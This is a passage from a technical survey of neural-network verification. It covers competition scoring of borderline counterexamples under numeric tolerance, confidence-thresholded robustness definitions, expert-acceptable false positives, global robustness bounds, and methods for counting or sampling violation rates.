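The tolerance helps a tool whose real counterexample narrowly fails the replay, but it also lets in near-violations. For example, the small network from the earlier sections could be required to choose class 1 on the region from −1 to about 1.33333302, an endpoint that single precision can represent exactly. The lowest margin is at that endpoint and equals 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. Single precision computes this margin without rounding, so the property holds both in exact arithmetic and in single precision.

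Suppose tool A proves the property and tool B returns the endpoint as a counterexample. With exact checking, A earns 10 points and B loses 150. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the organisers accept the endpoint, so B earns 10 points. B has then met the burden of proof, so A's "verified" counts as incorrect and A loses 150 points instead of earning 10, even though its proof is still valid.

The table compares the two scorings for the main track. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for exact checking and the second for the tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

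| Tool | "Violated" answers credited | "Verified" answers credited | Incorrect results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 0 | 1,566.9 → 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 5 → 17 | 1,430.2 → 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 0 → 2 | 1,228.4 → 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 → 908 | 2 → 20 | 987.2 → 954.6 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 → 728 | 0 → 19 | 796.4 → 697.3 |
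| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 0 | 740.3 → 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 → 740 | 55 → 437 | 593.3 → 529.0 |

For every tool, the number of incorrect results rose by as much as the number of credited "verified" answers fell. All 433 new errors were therefore "verified" answers that the organisers had accepted under exact checking. SobolBox gave 382 of them. Since it does not prove its "verified" answers, many of these could be real mistakes. PyRAT computes proofs that allow for rounding, so its two new errors could be valid proofs that were marked wrong because of a near-violation. The totals don't show which of the two tools' answers were actually wrong.

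*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025) told participants that NNV and nnenum had swapped fifth and sixth place, the only change in the ranking. NNV lost 99.1 points. nnenum gained half a point although its answers and errors stayed the same, presumably because the best tool on some benchmark lost points and the rescaling raised the other tools' scores. The same effect would explain why α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points without any additional correct answers. Its score of 1,600 is the maximum for 16 benchmarks.

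SobolBox's 382 new errors lowered its score by 61,120 points before rescaling, but its final score fell by only 64.3. The rule that turns negative totals into zero probably removed most of the loss. The small change in the ranking therefore understates how many verdicts depended on the tolerance.

### What the 2025 results leave unexplained

A tolerance should also help the tools that found the borderline counterexamples. In the example, B goes from an incorrect result to a credited "violated" answer. But in the table, no tool gained "violated" answers or had fewer incorrect results, even though 433 "verified" answers were overturned.

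This pattern would arise if the "exact" scoring already credited borderline counterexamples to the tools that found them, because the tolerance would then only have allowed those counterexamples to refute other tools. It could also come from an eighth tool, which withdrew during the evaluation and does not appear in the table. Kaulen and colleagues mention neither explanation when they discuss the two scorings.

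SobolBox gives one answer per instance, so at least 382 instances must have been borderline, with a counterexample that passed with the tolerance and none that passed without it. That is more than a third of the number of violations credited to α,β-CROWN. Margins within a millionth of zero are unlikely to be that common by chance.

The high number may come from inputs at the edge of the input region. Attacks often push an input to the edge, as gradient descent does on the small network when it stops at x = 1.3. If the tool then rounds the input when writing it to a file, the input can end up just outside the region, and an exact check rejects it even if the network clearly misclassifies it. This explanation works only if the tolerance covered inputs as well as outputs, which Kaulen and colleagues do not specify.

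### The 2026 rule

In 2026 the organisers separated the two kinds of tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem. A property can hold on the original region and fail on a slightly larger one. One tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both could count as correct.

On [−1, 1.3333], for example, the small network's lowest margin is 0.0001, so the property holds. With an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a tool could submit x = 1.33335. The network misclassifies that input, with a margin of −0.00005, but the input is outside the region. An input tolerance matters more for steeper networks. If the margin can change by M per unit of input, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input can have the same effect as a threshold of up to M × 10⁻⁴ on the margin, or 0.1 for M = 1,000.

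The organisers now check a counterexample in three steps.

1. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and the other software, always on a CPU.
3. They compare the result with the output constraints. If it satisfies them exactly, the counterexample is "correct". If it satisfies them only to within 10⁻⁴, it is "correct with tolerance".

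Both classes earn the full 10 points. But only a "correct" counterexample can turn another tool's "verified" into an error.

The difference in treatment makes sense because a tool cannot control the organisers' rounding, but it can check that the input it writes to the file lies inside the region and move it slightly if it does not.

This rule changes the outcome of the earlier disagreement between A and B, because B's input is inside the region and its margin of 0.00000095 is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation.

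| Check | Tool A, "verified" | Tool B, "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 10 | −150 |
| tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | −150 | 10 |
| 2026 rule | 10 | 10 |

A no longer loses points for a valid proof. The two answers still contradict each other and both earn full points, but the organisers no longer treat B's input as evidence that A is wrong.

This rule avoids penalising valid proofs, but it also lets some missed failures through. Suppose the true margin is −0.0000001, so the property fails, but the organisers' machine computes a small positive margin. The tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but so does a tool that wrongly answered "verified".

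It also means that verifiers lose no points for small false alarms. A δ-complete verifier like Charon, with δ a little below 10⁻⁴, could return near-violations and score as many points for them as for proofs. The effect of the allowance, like that of any fixed δ, depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores were all 1,000 times as large, B's margin would be 0.00095, and the organisers would reject the same input and deduct 150 points.

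### How often the new class mattered

The 2026 benchmark tables have no column for counterexamples that were correct only within tolerance, but the totals for the adaptive cruise control benchmark imply that there were at least two. The benchmark has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 "verified" answers and Vibecheck for 17 "violated" ones, a total of 51, so the organisers accepted both answers on at least one instance. Vibecheck's counterexample there must have been correct only within tolerance, because an exact one would have brought α,β-CROWN a penalty, and α,β-CROWN had none. PyRAT also had 17 accepted counterexamples, so the same reasoning applies to it, possibly on the same instance.

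A single disputed instance could have changed the result. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on this benchmark, and Vibecheck and PyRAT scored 98 each. The following figures assume that the three tools disagreed on only one instance. If the organisers had let a counterexample within 10⁻⁴ refute a proof, α,β-CROWN would have dropped to 69.4, and the other two would have risen to 100. Vibecheck would then have beaten α,β-CROWN by 576.0 to 569.4 in the competition's second track, which included this benchmark, instead of losing by 600.0 to 574.0. If the organisers had instead rejected the borderline counterexamples as errors, Vibecheck and PyRAT would each have dropped to 66 on the benchmark.

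### What the organisers consider unsolved

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' own run of the network also involves rounding, which can still change the class of an input extremely close to the boundary. Fixing the software and the tolerance makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but another implementation might give a different one. The processor also varies between tools, because the organisers replay each counterexample on the type of machine that the tool's team chose. In 2026, three teams chose a different type from the other ten.

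Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers look for counterexamples that work on all hardware. A tool could do this by searching past the first counterexample until it finds one whose margin is further below zero than rounding could explain. For the small network, x = 1.4 is such a counterexample on [−1, 1.4], but none exists on [−1, 4/3], where the only exact counterexample is a tie.

In the longer term, the organisers want to require evidence for "verified" answers too, in the form of a proof that another program can check. A borderline counterexample would then no longer be the only evidence in a dispute.

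## Should a violation count when the network is unsure?

The competition's tolerance covers margins so close to zero that rounding could change the verdict. Some users want to ignore much larger violations if the network's wrong answer has low confidence. If a network labels a horse as a deer with 24% confidence, that is an exact counterexample to robustness, but a system that ignores low-confidence answers would never act on that label.

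The usual measure of confidence is softmax, which turns the scores y₁, …, yₘ into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in class t = 100 · e^(yₜ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ))

In the small network from the earlier sections, class 0 scores 8 and class 1 scores 6 at x = 2, so the network's confidence in class 0 is 88.1%. At x = 1.4 the scores are 5.6 and 5.4, and the confidence is 55.0%. Both inputs are exact counterexamples if the property requires class 1.

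### Relaxed and strong robustness

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) defines two alternatives to ordinary local robustness. Under relaxed robustness, a misclassification counts as a violation only if its confidence is at least a threshold τ. Strong robustness applies when the network classifies the reference input with a confidence of at least τ₁. Every input in the region must then get the same class with a confidence above a lower threshold τ₂, so a drop in confidence to τ₂ or below is a violation even if the class doesn't change.

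In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a horse with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range can make the network misclassify it as a deer, but with only 24.13% confidence, and "horse" is close behind at 20.42%. An ordinary verifier reports a violation. With τ = 80%, the verifier instead proved that no misclassification in the region reaches the threshold. The same network classifies a ship with 96.17% confidence, and within the same radius there is an image that it still classifies as a ship, but with only 22.21% confidence. Only strong robustness treats that image as a violation.

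In *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, Afzal (2026) proves that strong robustness implies ordinary robustness, which implies relaxed robustness. The first implication requires the reference input to reach τ₁, because otherwise strong robustness holds trivially.

### Converting a confidence into a margin

Most verifiers work with linear conditions on the scores, and softmax is not linear. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the confidence with the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Dividing the softmax formula through by e^(yₜ) shows how the two are related. The winning class contributes 1 to the denominator and the runner-up contributes e^(−gap). Each of the other m − 2 classes contributes something between 0 and e^(−gap), so

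100 / (1 + (m − 1)·e^(−gap)) ≤ confidence ≤ 100 / (1 + e^(−gap))

With two classes the bounds are equal and the conversion is exact. With more, a given gap corresponds to a range of confidences. To be sure of catching every misclassification with a confidence of b or more, the verifier has to use the upper bound. Setting it equal to b gives the gap

δ = −ln(100/b − 1)

For b = 80%, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the verifier looks for an input at which some wrong class leads every other class by at least 1.39. If it proves that there is none, no misclassification in the region has a confidence above 80%. If it finds one, that input's confidence is only guaranteed to be at least the lower bound, which for ten classes is 100 / (1 + 9/4), or about 31%. The tool may therefore report a misclassification with about 31% confidence although the user asked for 80%.

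The guarantee gets weaker as the number of classes grows. The table uses the class counts of the study's datasets, which are ten each for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, 43 for German traffic signs and 1,000 for ImageNet.

| Threshold b | Gap δ | Guaranteed confidence, 10 classes | 43 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 14.3% | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 30.8% | 8.7% | 0.40% |
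| 90% | 2.20 | 50.0% | 17.6% | 0.89% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 67.9% | 31.1% | 1.87% |

These are worst cases, in which all the losing classes tie. Running the network on the returned input gives the network's actual confidence. If that confidence is below the threshold, another input in the region may still reach it.

At b = 50% the gap is zero, so the test reports every misclassification, just as an ordinary robustness check does. Afzal's guarantee covers only thresholds of 50% and above, so this method can't be used to ignore only errors made with confidence below, say, 30%.

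For strong robustness, the verifier has to prove that the confidence stays high, so it uses the lower bound instead. The required gap is δ = −ln((100/b − 1)/(m − 1)), which is about 1.35 for b = 30% and ten classes. A gap of 1.35 is compatible with a confidence of up to 79.4%, so here too the tool may report a fall to 30% when the confidence has fallen only to 79%.

### The same tests as signed thresholds

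Strong robustness is equivalent to setting a positive reporting threshold, δ, on the margin F(x). The required class must lead every other class by more than δ, so the verifier reports exactly the δ-counterexamples, including near-violations.

Relaxed robustness is similar to a negative threshold but can report fewer failures. A wrong class that leads every other class by δ also leads the required class by δ, so every reported input has F(x) ≤ −δ. The converse fails with three or more classes. Suppose the required class scores 0 and two wrong classes score 3 and 2.9. The margin is −3, a large violation, but the top class leads the second by only 0.1 and has 51% confidence. Relaxed robustness at 80% confidence does not count this input, because the confidence is split between two wrong answers. It therefore excludes every failure that a threshold of t = −1.39 would exclude, and some much larger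 ones.

The conversion is exact for the small network because it has only two classes. On [−1, 2] the property fails from x ≈ 1.333 upwards, but relaxed robustness with an 80% confidence threshold counts only inputs from about 1.795 upwards as violations. For strong robustness, suppose the reference input is x = 0, where class 1 has a confidence of 73.1%, with τ₁ = 70% and τ₂ = 60%. The verifier then reports every input from about 1.198 upwards, including x = 1.3, where the network still chooses class 1 but with only 52.5% confidence.

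### What the thresholds changed in practice

A relaxed violation requires some wrong class to lead all the others by δ, which is an "or" of several "ands". Many verifiers handle such combinations badly. Afzal and colleagues avoid this by adding a few layers to the end of the network, so the verifier only has to compare a single output with a fixed number. A sum of ReLUs is zero exactly when none of their inputs is positive, which expresses "and". Subtracting the result from a constant reverses its meaning, so the next layer can express "or". This translation can loosen each condition by up to 0.0002, but none of the counterexamples they found was wrong for this reason.

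The evaluation covers 8,870 benchmarks, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. The networks and images come from 458 problems in past verification competitions, so the 8,870 benchmarks presumably include each problem many times, under different properties and thresholds. The tests of relaxed robustness used thresholds of 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, with α,β-CROWN as the main verifier.

With no threshold, α,β-CROWN found violations in 18 of the 90 digit problems and 44 of the 305 CIFAR-10 problems. On both datasets, raising the threshold led to fewer violations and more proofs. It also reduced timeouts, because a stricter definition of failure leaves less to search. No digit problem timed out at thresholds above 80%.

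The digit results are weak evidence about robustness, however. On every reference image, these networks gave the correct digit a confidence below 57.5%, so unsurprisingly few errors reached the 80% threshold. The same low confidence made strong robustness trivial for all 90 problems at τ₁ = 57.5%. When Afzal and colleagues repeated that test with τ₁ = 22%, every problem was either trivial or violated once τ₂ was above 15%.

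On the traffic-sign networks, the thresholds had no effect. Of 45 problems, 42 were violated and three timed out at every threshold tested from 0% to 95%, and in an additional run at 98%. In one case, changing each pixel by at most 5/255 made the network classify an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence. Afzal and colleagues consider such errors more dangerous than low-confidence ones, because a person might check an uncertain answer before relying on it.

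The count of 42 doesn't prove that all 42 errors were that confident. With 43 classes, a report at the 98% threshold guarantees a confidence of only 53.8%. The networks also gave 100% confidence to every reference image, which suggests that their scores are very large. Like the margin, softmax confidence depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in the small network is multiplied by ten, the confidence of the error at x = 1.4 rises from 55.0% to 88.1%, so the error now counts at an 80% threshold.

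The verifier was run on 18 ImageNet problems. Without a confidence threshold, it found a violation in one, verified six and timed out on 11. The violation was an image of a carpenter's kit that the network labelled an abacus with 38.23% confidence. On this problem, the verifier timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80%, and proved at 90% and 95% that no error reached the threshold. Finding a low-confidence error was therefore not enough to rule out confident ones nearby, and doing so required a proof.

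### Which counterexamples would an expert accept?

Another reason to discount a counterexample is that the network's answer may be defensible. Some handwritten digits look like both a 1 and a 7, and a small change to such an image can move the network from one reasonable answer to the other. The objection here is that the property is too strict. The property still fails, so the counterexample is not a false alarm in the sense used so far.

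Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tried to measure how often a counterexample is a false positive, meaning that a domain expert would accept the network's label for the changed image. Because no expert could look at thousands of images, they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counts as acceptable if about 30% of the ensemble chooses it (three of the nine, or four of the 13), so an image can have more than one acceptable label.

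The experiments used α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images per dataset, with three networks for each dataset and two perturbation radii for the digits. Across all the digit networks, the ensemble accepted the network's label for 190 of 3,320 counterexamples, or 5.7%. For CIFAR-10, it accepted 75 of 2,231, or 3.4%. The paper's rates of 6.9% and 1.95% match only those for the first network in each table, at a radius of 0.03.

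For those two networks, the researchers also checked the ensemble's judgements by hand.

| Dataset | Counterexamples | False positives according to the ensemble | False positives by hand | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 | 79 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 | 35 | 8 |

Manual checking put the false-positive rate at 11.4% for digits (the paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts) and 5.7% for CIFAR-10. The ensemble found fewer than half of the false positives among the digits and fewer than a quarter in CIFAR-10. About a third of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples it classed as false positives were genuine errors. Classifiers trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what a person would see. The ensemble is too unreliable to excuse individual counterexamples, and it underestimated the false-positive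 rate on both datasets.

The researchers then changed the property to permit any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image, so the verifier had to find an input that the network gave some other label. On the same digit network, the number of false positives, as judged by hand, fell from 79 to 22, out of 682 counterexamples. Only 13 more images were verified as robust. So for at least 44 of the 79 images with a debatable counterexample, the verifier found an indefensible one under the new property (assuming that the same four images timed out in both runs). Even if a debatable counterexample is excused, the network may therefore not be robust around that image.

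The study doesn't report the network's confidence in the debatable counterexamples, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would separate them from the genuine errors. It probably wouldn't on this network, which is one of the digit networks with low confidence everywhere. A threshold of 80% would probably discard most of the 616 genuine errors along with the 79 debatable counterexamples.

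### Robustness for every input

Local robustness requires that no small change to one reference input alters its class. A global version would require this for every input. No useful classifier can satisfy that, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. Global definitions therefore need a way to exclude inputs near a boundary, and one way is to ignore inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

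*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) requires a network to give two close inputs the same class if its confidence in either one is above κ. With a different notion of "close", the same definition covers fairness. Two job applicants who differ in a sensitive attribute such as age, but hardly in anything else, must get the same decision if the network is confident about either of them.

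The verifier has to consider two inputs, so Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network into one larger network. They approximate softmax with the same upper and lower bounds as above and implement the method in the verifier Marabou. They can also search for the lowest confidence at which the property holds, repeating the check with different values of κ and halving the range each time.

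This definition is stricter than relaxed robustness. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly with 97% confidence, and a small change makes it choose another class with 55% confidence. Relaxed robustness at 80% does not count this as a violation, but the global property at 80% does, because the network was confident about the first image. The global property also covers the opposite case, where a low-confidence correct answer becomes a high-confidence wrong one.

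### The smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute the cut-off directly. Their tool, VHAGaR, takes a class and a kind of change, such as brightening an image or blackening part of it, and searches for the smallest confidence above which the change can never alter the network's classification of inputs in that class. They define confidence as the margin F(x) for that class, so they don't need to approximate softmax.

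In the small network, suppose the change can move x by up to 0.1. A class-1 input can then reach the boundary at 4/3 only if x is at least 1.233. The largest margin among those inputs is 0.3, so every class-1 input with a margin above 0.3 is safe.

VHAGaR solves the problem from the other side, by looking for the input with the largest margin that the change can still flip. It states this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input p and output z, where p always lies between l and u, it adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

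z ≥ 0,  z ≥ p,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ p − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force z to equal p when a = 1, so the ReLU is on, and force z to be 0 when a = 0. The program contains the network twice, once for the original input and once for the changed one, so N ReLUs need 2N binary variables. The worst-case running time is exponential in that number.

VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways. If the change blackens a single pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver can treat its two variables as one. VHAGaR also runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with widely varying margins and tries to raise each input's margin while keeping that input vulnerable.

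Any vulnerable input that the tool finds gives a lower bound on the largest margin a vulnerable input can have, and the solver proves an upper bound. The bounds get closer as the tool runs, and the user can stop at any time with a valid range. Inputs with a margin above the upper bound are safe, and there is a known failure at the lower bound. It is not yet known whether inputs with margins between the two are safe.

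One test used a digit network with 550 neurons and a perturbation that blackens a 5 × 5 square near the centre of the image. For images classified as 5, the bound was 2 for a switch to 4 and 13 for a switch to 0. An image classified as 5 with a margin of 6 is therefore safe from switching to 4, but has no guarantee against switching to 0.

A bound of 13 may protect few real images of a 5, or none. The largest margin that any input can produce on this network is about 38.6, and the largest in the dataset is on average about 30% of that, or 11.6. For rotation by 10 degrees, the bound was at least 80% of the largest possible margin, far above the typical maximum for real digits. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that their property covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. Noise can therefore raise the bound to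 a level that has little relevance to real digits.

Using one number for a whole class can also miss safe inputs. If x in the small network can move by up to 0.5, the classification can flip at x = 0.9, where the margin is 1. No input has a larger margin, so the bound certifies no input as safe. Yet x = −1 also has a margin of 1, and no change of that size can flip its classification.

Sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a network look more robust than it is. In a test of whether a 3 × 3 black square could turn a 2 into a 3, VHAGaR computed the exact bound within three hours. Two sampling methods, each using 70,000 images, gave values about a third as high. A user who relied on those values would have treated many vulnerable inputs as safe.

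### When a confidence threshold is justified

The simplest objection to ignoring low-confidence errors is that softmax confidence may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Without checking, we can't assume that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A network can also pass a relaxed test by having low confidence on every input. Dividing all its scores by a large enough number brings every confidence close to 100/m percent for m classes (10% for ten), so no error reaches any reasonable threshold.

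An attacker can also search for confident errors. Afzal reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see. This is a good reason not to dismiss a counterexample just because its confidence is low, as an attacker may find a more confident one nearby. Such attacks are a weaker objection to relaxed robustness, because a proof covers every input in the region, including any the attacker could choose.

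The threshold makes most sense when the surrounding system rejects low-confidence answers, for example by passing them to a person. Athavale and colleagues describe an earlier method that builds rejection into the classifier, which gives no class when the top two are too close. If a system acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence, it rejects a wrong answer with 55% confidence. A relaxed proof for a threshold just below 80% then shows that no input in the region leads the system to act on a wrong answer. This holds even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the system and the proof use the same confidence value.

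The verifier and the deployed system have to use the same confidence threshold. Developers often recalibrate a network after training by dividing its scores by a constant. If they divide by 2, a confidence of 80% between two classes requires a gap of 2.77 in the original scores instead of 1.39, so a proof about the old confidences doesn't carry over unchanged. A system that rejects answers by the gap between the top two scores would avoid the conversion error, since the verifier checks that gap.

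Rejecting an input can also cause problems. An attacker who can't cause a wrong action may still be able to cause a rejection, as with the ship whose confidence fell to 22%. Strong robustness rules out such rejections if τ₂ is at least the system's cut-off. With ten classes and a cut-off of 80%, the verifier has to prove that the correct class leads every other by more than 3.58. To rule out wrong actions, it only has to prove that no wrong class leads all the others by 1.39 or more. A network could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does with rejected inputs.

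If the system always acts on the highest-ranked answer, the network's uncertainty does not justify ignoring a violation. The collision-avoidance networks described earlier recommend the advisory with the best score, however small its lead. The aircraft receives the same wrong advisory whether the margin is narrow or wide, so ignoring the narrow cases would miss failures.

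## Does it matter how many inputs fail?

In every test so far, a single input can be enough to reject a network. A user who expects random disturbances rather than an attacker may care more about how often the network fails. That user can reject the network only if more than a stated share of the input region violates the property.

This share is called the violation rate. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define it as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in the region. They treat inputs as points on a fine grid, which makes both numbers finite. On a continuous region where every input is equally likely, the rate is a ratio of lengths, areas or volumes. On [−1, 1.4], the small network from the earlier sections fails from x = 4/3 upwards, a length of 0.067 out of 2.4, or 2.8%. This rate is within a limit of 5% but exceeds a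 limit of 1%.

A margin threshold limits how badly a network can fail, while a violation rate measures how much of the region it fails on. Suppose one network has a margin of −0.01 on half the region, and another has a margin of −50 on a millionth of it. A margin threshold of −0.3 passes the first network and rejects the second, while a 1% limit on the violation rate does the opposite.

Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the margins but not the violation rate. The rate does depend on the region, however. If the region grows from [−1, 1.4] to [−11, 1.4], the small network's rate drops from 2.8% to 0.5%, although the failing inputs are the same. A rate of zero also doesn't prove the property. On [−1, 4/3], the only failure is the tie at the right-hand end, and because a single point has no length, the rate is zero even though the property fails.

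### Exact counting

To compute the rate exactly, Marzari and colleagues run an ordinary complete verifier twice on the region, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates it, the rate is 0%, and if no input satisfies it, the rate is 100%. Otherwise they cut the region in half and repeat both checks on each half. They then add up the sizes of the pieces in which every input violates the property.

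On [−1, 1.4], the first five cuts each split off a piece without failures, leaving [1.325, 1.4]. The sixth cut divides this into [1.325, 1.3625], which is still mixed, and [1.3625, 1.4], where every input fails. No cut lands exactly on 4/3, so the process ends only because the grid is finite.

Marzari and colleagues call this counting problem #DNN-Verification and prove that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network with exactly one violating input for each assignment that makes the formula true. In their tests, exact counting took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

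### Proven bounds on the rate

A user can also stop counting early. After six cuts in the example, 1/64 of the region certainly fails and another 1/64 is undecided, so the violation rate lies between 1.6% and 3.1%. Boetius and colleagues base their probabilistic branch and bound on this idea. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided pieces with the highest probability, computes bounds on the network's output for each, sets aside those where the property holds everywhere or fails everywhere, and cuts up the rest. The total probability of the failing pieces is a proven lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the undecided pieces gives a proven upper bound.

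With suitable rules for choosing and cutting pieces, the two bounds converge to the true rate as long as inputs with a margin of exactly zero have a total probability of zero. The tie at x = 4/3, which could keep Charon's exact test running forever, doesn't prevent convergence here because the probability of the undecided piece around it shrinks towards zero. The method works with any input distribution for which the probability of a box can be calculated, although the published version does not account for rounding errors in those calculations.

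### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, a randomised algorithm by Marzari and colleagues, avoids most of the counting in a different way. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count its violating inputs exactly. Each violating input had a 1/2ˢ chance of ending up in that piece, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average.

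A single estimate can still be far too high, so CountingProVe multiplies it by 2^(−β) for a small β. By Markov's inequality, the reduced estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe then repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability that this happens is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Since either bound can be wrong, the confidence that both are right is 98.4%, slightly below the 99% that the paper gives.

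The table shows results for property 2 on three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network. CountingProVe took about 4 hours.

| Network | Exact rate | Branch and bound, 1 minute | Branch and bound, 1 hour | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.30–3.61% |
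| 4,9 | 0.15% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.10–2.61% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 1.96–4.65% |

If at most 1% of inputs may fail, branch and bound rejects network 5,8 within one minute. Within an hour, it also rejects 4,3 and accepts 4,9. CountingProVe rejects 5,8 and 4,3 too, but leaves 4,9 undecided.

One reason Marzari and colleagues give for counting violations is to rank unsafe networks, but CountingProVe's intervals are too wide for that here. They are 2.83 percentage points wide on average across the 34 networks tested, and all of them contain 2.4%, so the results don't show that any of these networks fails more often than another. Part of the width comes from β, which at 0.02 keeps the upper bound at about 1.4% or more even for a network that never fails. On five networks that satisfy property 3, and so have a true violation rate of zero, the upper bounds were between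 2.26% and 2.88%.

### What a random sample can establish

Testing random inputs often gives a tighter bound with much less work. If the violation rate is p or more, the probability that n independent random inputs all pass is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this falls to one in a thousand when

n = ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,904.3

So if 6,905 sampled inputs all pass, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. The confidence describes the method. If the rate were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would pass completely at most once in a thousand attempts. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or its number of input variables.

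If one of the 6,905 inputs fails, the bound on the failure rate rises only to about 0.13%, but the user now has an exact counterexample. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 6.9 million inputs, all passing. A sample can easily miss failures much rarer than the limit. If one input in 10,000 fails, a sample of 6,905 has an even chance of containing no failure.

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested a million random inputs to ACAS Xu network 2,1 in 0.6 seconds, and 99.25% passed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the violation rate is between 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took 246 minutes on the same network and gave a wider interval, from 0.45% to 5.01%.

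Sampling is this effective because the estimate only has to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Estimating a very small rate to within a constant factor is much harder, since it requires distinguishing that rate from zero. Marzari and colleagues point out that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee such an estimate unless P = NP.

### Finding regions that rarely fail

A violation rate doesn't show where the failures are. In the same paper, Marzari and colleagues introduce ε-ProVe, which divides the input region into boxes and tests a random sample in each. It labels a box safe if every sampled input passes and unsafe if every one fails. It cuts mixed boxes in half until they reach a minimum size ε. Developers could then retrain the network on the parts that it did not label safe.

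"Safe" here means that at most a stated share of the box fails. With a sample of 3,500 inputs per box, that share is 0.5%, and the guarantee holds for up to 10,000 boxes at once with 99.9% confidence. On network 2,1, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the region. The violation rate is at most about 3.0%, counting every input outside the boxes and 0.5% of those inside as failures. On network 3,3, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe after one sample, and a conventional verifier confirmed that the property holds throughout the region.

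Boetius and colleagues compared their branch and bound algorithm with ε-ProVe on 36 cases. In 13 of them, branch and bound was faster and proved a tighter upper bound. ε-ProVe's bounds hold only with high confidence.

### The same sample for every margin threshold

A tester who records each random input's margin, not just whether it passes, can use the same sample to estimate the share of inputs with margins at or below any threshold t. For the small network on [−1, 1.4], a sample of 6,905 should contain about 192 exact counterexamples (2.8%), with margins of 0 or less, and about 384 δ-counterexamples for δ = 0.2 (5.6%), with margins of 0.2 or less. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the estimates for all thresholds are simultaneously within 2.4 percentage points of the true shares with 99.9% confidence, so the tester can choose t after seeing the results.

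The lowest margin in the sample gives a stronger guarantee, based on a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks that ε-ProVe also uses. If the lowest of 6,905 margins is 0.4, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of the region has a margin below 0.4.

In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari notes that this limits how many inputs have margins below the sampled minimum, but not how far below. The thesis adds two ways to limit that distance. One uses a bound on the margin's slope to limit how far the lowest sampled margin can be above the true minimum m*. Like the evenly spaced test points described earlier, this is impractical for networks with many input dimensions, because getting close to the worst input would take too many samples.

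The other method uses the gap between the two lowest sampled margins, Y₁ and Y₂. Suppose that the share of inputs with a margin within z of m* is proportional to zᵃ for small z. For large samples, the following then holds with probability of about 1 − p:

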